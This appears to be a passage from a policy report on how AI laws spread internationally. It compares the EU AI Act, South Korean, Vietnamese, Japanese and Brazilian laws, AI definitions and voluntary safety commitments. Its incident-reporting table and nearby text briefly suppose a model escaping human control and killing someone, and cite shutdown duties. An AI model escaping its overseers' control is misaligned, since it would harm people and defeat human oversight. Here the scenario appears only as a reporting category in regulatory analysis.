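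Chatbot bills would allow a more precise comparison, because they concern the same victims but only some require companies to determine users' ages. If the bills without age checks pass more often in similar legislatures, cost or complexity probably matters. Frontier bills allow the reverse comparison, because some sponsors combine catastrophic risk with child safety, as Utah's did, while others propose the same frontier duties alone. If the combined bills pass more often, visible victims probably help, although they were not enough to pass Utah's bill.

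To estimate the effect of the 2026 incidents, researchers could compare frontier bills with other AI bills before and after that summer:

effect = (F2027 − F2026) − (A2027 − A2026)

Here F is the percentage of legislatures that pass a frontier bill in a given year, and A is the percentage that pass some other AI bill. If F rose from 2 to 12 percent while A rose from 60 to 65 percent, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points. Researchers should calculate the effect on bills introduced separately, since an incident might produce many proposals and few laws. They would also have to account for Congress, because a new threat to preempt frontier laws could discourage states from passing them at the same time as the incidents encouraged it.

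## How AI rules spread between countries

AI rules spread between countries even though no country can preempt another's AI law or make another country update a clause it has copied. People disagree about how this happens. Some expect governments to follow the European Union (EU), which passed the first broad law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. Others think similar rules appear because the same experts and companies take part in each country's debate. A government may also borrow a few clauses and otherwise keep to its own plans.

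### The Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on rules in the rest of the world. In its de facto form, companies apply an EU rule to what they sell elsewhere, even though no law there requires it. This works much like the California effect. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rule.

Bradford set five conditions for the Brussels effect. The EU must have a market that companies do not want to leave, officials who can write and enforce complex rules, and stricter rules than other places. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than investors' money. Companies must also find it cheaper to make one product for everyone than a separate version for the EU.

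A company that faces a new EU rule therefore has two decisions to make. It will stay in the EU if its profits there exceed the cost of complying. It will then sell the compliant version everywhere if:

cost of keeping a separate version + gain from customers' added trust > profit lost by complying elsewhere

Suppose a separate version would cost a company $30 million a year, and customers outside the EU would spend $5 million more on a product they trusted. If compliance loses the company $20 million outside the EU, it will sell one version. If the loss rises to $60 million because the rule makes the product refuse requests that those customers value, the company will keep two versions.

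Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a similar list of conditions to the first draft of the AI Act. The draft's heaviest duties fell on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, estimated that complying would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing these systems. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply some of these duties worldwide, especially for medical devices and software that manages workers. They did not expect the same for chatbot labels, because a company can easily show a label only in some regions. They also thought that other governments would copy parts of the act, and that the EU would have more influence than the United States or China.

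Nobody can yet check most of the forecast about companies, because the duties for high-risk systems have not begun. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment, which the law firm Cooley dates to July 27, postponed them. The EU has been less willing to impose strict rules than the forecast assumed.

The forecast about governments has a mixed record. Vietnam copied a good deal from the EU, but South Korea took its threshold for frontier models from the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung also suggested that California's AI rules might influence federal law, and the Great American AI Act later borrowed heavily from one of them, SB 53.

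Siegmann and Anderljung warned that similar laws alone do not show a Brussels effect. They recommended checking which jurisdiction acted first and tracing how the idea spread.

### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its provider to also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack. Officials can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. US state frontier laws don't give officials this power.

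The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The EU also has no revenue test, so a start-up with a large enough model has the same basic duties as Google.

The act describes these duties only broadly. The details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

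Under that chapter, a developer must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. It must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and may not release a model that exceeds that level. None of the three state laws contains such a rule. But each developer sets its own level, so a lax one can still release a model that a careful one would hold back. The European public may also see less than Californians, because developers have to publish a summary of their frameworks only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

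The table lists the main dates after the Digital Omnibus amendment. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, notes that the amendment did not change the schedule for general-purpose models. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines |
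| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into other products |

The amendment delayed the EU's rules on hiring software and medical devices but kept those on the most capable models. It also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

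The EU also covers more kinds of harm than the states do, which affects what companies must report. CSIS finds that both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only the EU adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

| Event | EU Code of Practice | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | 5 days, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No report |
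| Loss of control of a model kills someone | 10 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| A model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | 2 days | No report unless the event meets one of the narrow definitions |
| A model violates fundamental rights | 15 days | No report |

The state laws shorten their deadlines to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. CSIS concludes that companies generally have longer to report in the EU. They do have longer than in New York, but after a death the EU's deadline is five days shorter than California's usual one.

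### The case for joint evolution

Caroli and Mehta of CSIS doubt that the EU exported its approach to frontier AI rules. They think the same people and companies shaped those rules in several places at once. They point out that the first influential text on the subject was American, and that EU negotiators used its compute threshold as a benchmark for their own.

California was also sometimes stricter than the EU. CSIS reports that EU member governments were reluctant to put any duties on frontier developers. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, a duty European legislators never considered. Experts told CSIS that even Europeans who strongly supported AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. If Californian legislators had simply been following the EU, they would probably not have begun with a bill that went so much further.

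Joint evolution explains well why the procedures are similar. Frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports appear in the EU code, the state laws and the companies' own documents. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who compared company frameworks with the code in 2025 and found that they largely matched. But the theory explains less well who has to follow those procedures. The same experts and companies took part on both sides of the Atlantic, yet the EU's threshold is lower and its list of harms is longer. Those choices seem to depend more on local politics.

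Caroli and Mehta also have a reason to play down European influence. They want Congress to build on the state laws, and they urge the US government not to see them as an import from Europe. But Caroli advises a political group in the European Parliament, so she knows the European side well.

A weakness of the joint evolution theory is that almost any two similar rules could have some adviser in common. The theory would be easier to test in countries where these experts and companies had less influence. CSIS observes that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent" from the process. If joint evolution is the main cause of the similarities, countries outside that process should have fewer frontier AI rules or different ones.

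### Four countries outside the EU

South Korea, Vietnam and Japan have passed general AI laws, and Brazil has been working on one since before ChatGPT.

| Country | Stage | Taken from the EU | Changed or added | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Extra duties for AI in sensitive uses, labels for AI content | US compute threshold, low fines | Yes, for very few models |
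| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk levels, conformity assessment, much terminology | National infrastructure rules, fewer bans | No separate duty |
| Japan | In force since 2025 | Very little | Planning and guidance without penalties | No separate duty |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in 2024 | Risk levels, bans, some duties for general-purpose models | Payment for copyrighted training material | Partly, in the Senate's text |

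Eichen describes South Korea's AI law as following the EU AI Act and Colorado's 2024 act, which Colorado has since replaced. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the law by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists "high-impact" uses of AI, including medical devices, hiring, loans and student assessment. Most of the listed uses are also on the EU's high-risk list.

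South Korea drew on the US standard for its compute threshold for frontier models, which the legislature left to a government decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set it at 10^26 operations after "considering overseas regulatory trends" and gave the US standard as its example. Governments rarely document a borrowing so clearly. An annex listed the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26, so the ministry knew of both when it chose the one that covered fewer models.

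Developers of systems above the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor safety incidents, and report the results to the minister, according to an article from NYCU, a Taiwanese university. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, lists two criteria besides compute: the system must use state-of-the-art technology and have the potential to broadly affect fundamental rights.

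*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that South Korean officials called these the first such safety duties in the world. The EU's had begun five months earlier, though South Korea may have been the first single country to impose them. Jie also reported that the government believed no existing model met the criteria. Epoch AI counted three models above 10^26, so either the government disagreed with such estimates or the other criteria excluded those models.

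South Korea's enforcement is also light. A company that ignores a corrective order can be fined at most 30 million won (about $20,300), while California's maximum is roughly fifty times as high. The government also promised to delay most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as a death. South Korea has a frontier safety law on paper, but it may not yet have applied to anyone.

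Vietnam's AI law is the clearest case of a government copying the EU. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes many of the law's concepts as lifted from the EU's AI Act. The law sorts AI systems into three risk levels (LuatVietnam, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15*, 2025). High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against legal and technical requirements, before anyone puts them into service. The law also distinguishes a system's provider from its "deployer", the EU's word for an organization that uses the system in its work.

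Like the EU, Vietnam's legislators banned certain kinds of manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but they left out the EU's bans on social scoring and on most live facial recognition by police in public places. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected liberal democracies to be the most likely to copy those limits on the state. Vietnam's legislators also added a rule that important AI applications in essential sectors must run on national infrastructure.

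The law has no compute threshold and no separate duty for frontier models, but some of its general rules could apply to them. It defines a serious incident as one that causes "or is likely to cause" significant damage, so a company might have to report a near miss that the US state laws don't cover. Officials can also request the suspension or recall of a system after an incident.

When Vietnam passed its AI law, the EU's high-risk rules had not yet produced any results it could learn from. Most companies whose systems were already in use in Vietnam have until March 1, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin nine months later, because EU legislators postponed them after Vietnam had passed its law. Vietnam's companies will therefore be among the first to find out whether the approach works.

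Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy, and it asks companies to cooperate with the government. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can offer guidance, but unlike the EU's AI Act, it has no penalties, risk levels or compute threshold. Japan is a large trading partner of the EU and its government knew the AI Act well, so its choice is good evidence that a government can decline the European model.

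In 2022, the lead legislator on an earlier AI bill in Brazil's lower house called the EU's efforts the main inspiration for proposed changes, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. This is evidence that the EU influenced Brazilian legislators before it had passed its own act. The current bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024. The Senate's text sorts systems by risk and bans some uses. It also puts duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, a term the EU also uses, but it does not define these models by compute. Developers would have to pay for copyrighted works they use in training, which the EU does not require.

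The bill has since stalled in the lower house. In June, Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) that the house's president had postponed the vote until the house reached a deal with the Senate. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's lead legislator in the lower house, was still promoting it in August during an election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

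China is harder to classify. It has issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services, mostly before the EU's act took effect. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned to submit a general AI law in 2023 and again in 2024, but its 2025 plan replaced that item with a vaguer promise of legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU, because it had often done so before. They also cautioned that China's existing rules left less room for copying, which so far appears to be right.

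### One definition across seven texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, wrote a definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The revised definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or content, that can influence their surroundings. Small differences between later versions of the definition help show which text each drafter used.

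| Text | Objectives | Outputs listed | Environment | Changes after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real or virtual | Not mentioned |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Adds content | Physical or virtual | Systems vary in adaptiveness |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Same four | Physical or virtual | System "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
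| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Same four | Physical or virtual | Systems vary in adaptiveness |
| South Korea, 2025 | Given | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Real and virtual | Adaptability |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Explicit or implicit | None listed | Physical or virtual | Not mentioned |
| Vietnam, 2025 | Explicit or implicit | Same four | Physical or virtual | System "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

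The EU also borrowed its definition of AI. The Commission's 2021 draft had defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques, but legislators replaced this with wording close to the OECD's. Vietnam's definition uses the EU's phrase about adaptiveness rather than the OECD's, so its drafters probably worked from the AI Act. South Korea's definition combines elements of both versions of the OECD's.

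Vietnam seems to have used a Korean text as well. Both countries' laws also define artificial intelligence itself as human intellectual abilities carried out electronically, and they list the same five examples in the same order: learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding language. This comparison relies on English translations, which can create or hide a match, but five shared examples in the same order are unlikely to be a coincidence.

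Europe and the OECD influenced each other, so the spread of this definition does not fit the idea of a single leader. European ideas influenced the OECD's 2019 principles on AI, according to research that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, and European lawmakers then used the OECD's wording. Sharing a definition also does very little to make safety rules alike, since California and Vietnam define AI in roughly the same way but require quite different things of the companies that make it.

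### Commitments, a convention and a compact

Governments can also agree on a text that binds nobody, or binds only governments, and hope that stricter laws will follow.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for severe risks and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. CSIS counts 20 signatories and thinks the text probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The commitments have no penalties. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B- for keeping them and other leading companies a C or worse.

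Companies' promise to hold back a dangerous model is stricter than anything in the three state laws. They may have accepted it because nobody could enforce it. The EU's code later included a similar rule, that a company must not exceed its own limit. A voluntary promise can therefore become a legal expectation, at least where legislators or officials want it to.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. Countries that ratify it must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country can apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or choose other measures for them. The treaty doesn't set a compute threshold or require models to be tested for dangerous abilities,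 so two countries could ratify it and still have very different rules for frontier models.

Britain is now trying to write its own text on frontier safety. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

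Three of these aims resemble duties in existing or proposed laws. But the compact has no agreed text yet, and "independent experts can check" could mean anything from a compulsory audit to a review by invitation. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the United States and China to join the compact. Most frontier developers work in those two countries, but to include them, the compact may have to leave out anything that either government dislikes. Britain also has no general AI law to offer as a model. Its government intends to seek international agreement before introducing one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

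### Model laws from the United Nations

The closest international parallel to the Uniform Law Commission is the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). Government delegations negotiate its model laws, which each country can enact with changes or ignore. Its 1985 model law on arbitration has influenced legislation in more than 85 countries, and its 1996 model law on electronic commerce in more than 80. These counts include loose adaptations, so they overstate how uniform the laws are.

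The electronic commerce model also influenced American law. Three years later, the Uniform Law Commission adapted the model's main rule, on the validity of electronic records, for UETA, which almost every US state then adopted.

UNCITRAL's successful model laws resemble the Uniform Law Commission's in that they make business across borders easier and take little from anyone. In 2024 UNCITRAL adopted a model law on automated contracting, which covers contracts that AI systems help to make but not the safety of those systems. A model law on frontier safety would impose costs on a few powerful companies in a few countries, and those countries' delegations would help to write it. Even if they agreed on a text, it could still take decades to spread, as UNCITRAL's model law on arbitration took about four decades to reach its present spread.

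### Countries with few regulators or no frontier developers

A country that copies an EU rule still lacks the EU's market and officials, which are two of Bradford's conditions, so the rule may have little effect on a foreign developer. A company may change a model if the EU threatens to keep it off the EU market, but it may simply leave a small country that makes the same threat.

Complex rules can also overload a small administration. In Vietnam's law, six of the seven articles on classifying and managing risk leave further details to the government. Officials must decide which systems are high-risk, who can assess them and how companies should report incidents. Baker McKenzie notes that, although the law uses EU terminology, it has many discrepancies and vague points that the government still has to clarify. The EU has far more specialists, yet it delayed its own rules partly because it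 struggled with similar work.

A country with no frontier developer may also have more urgent problems, such as fraud that uses cloned voices. Requiring companies to publish frameworks would add little there, because anyone can already read the ones they publish for California. Officials might do more good by enforcing consumer law against the people who deploy AI locally.

That is a reason to copy selectively, but not to ignore frontier models. A frontier model can fail and hurt people in a country that had no part in building it, and officials there will need someone to contact. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies without a local office to appoint a representative; one threshold is a million daily users. Vietnam requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal contact point in the country.

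Smaller countries could also rely on tests done by others, as insurance regulators rely on examinations by an insurer's home state. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute. For a government that cannot hire its own testers, access to the institute's findings may be more useful than copying the AI Act, if Britain and the AI companies agree to share them.
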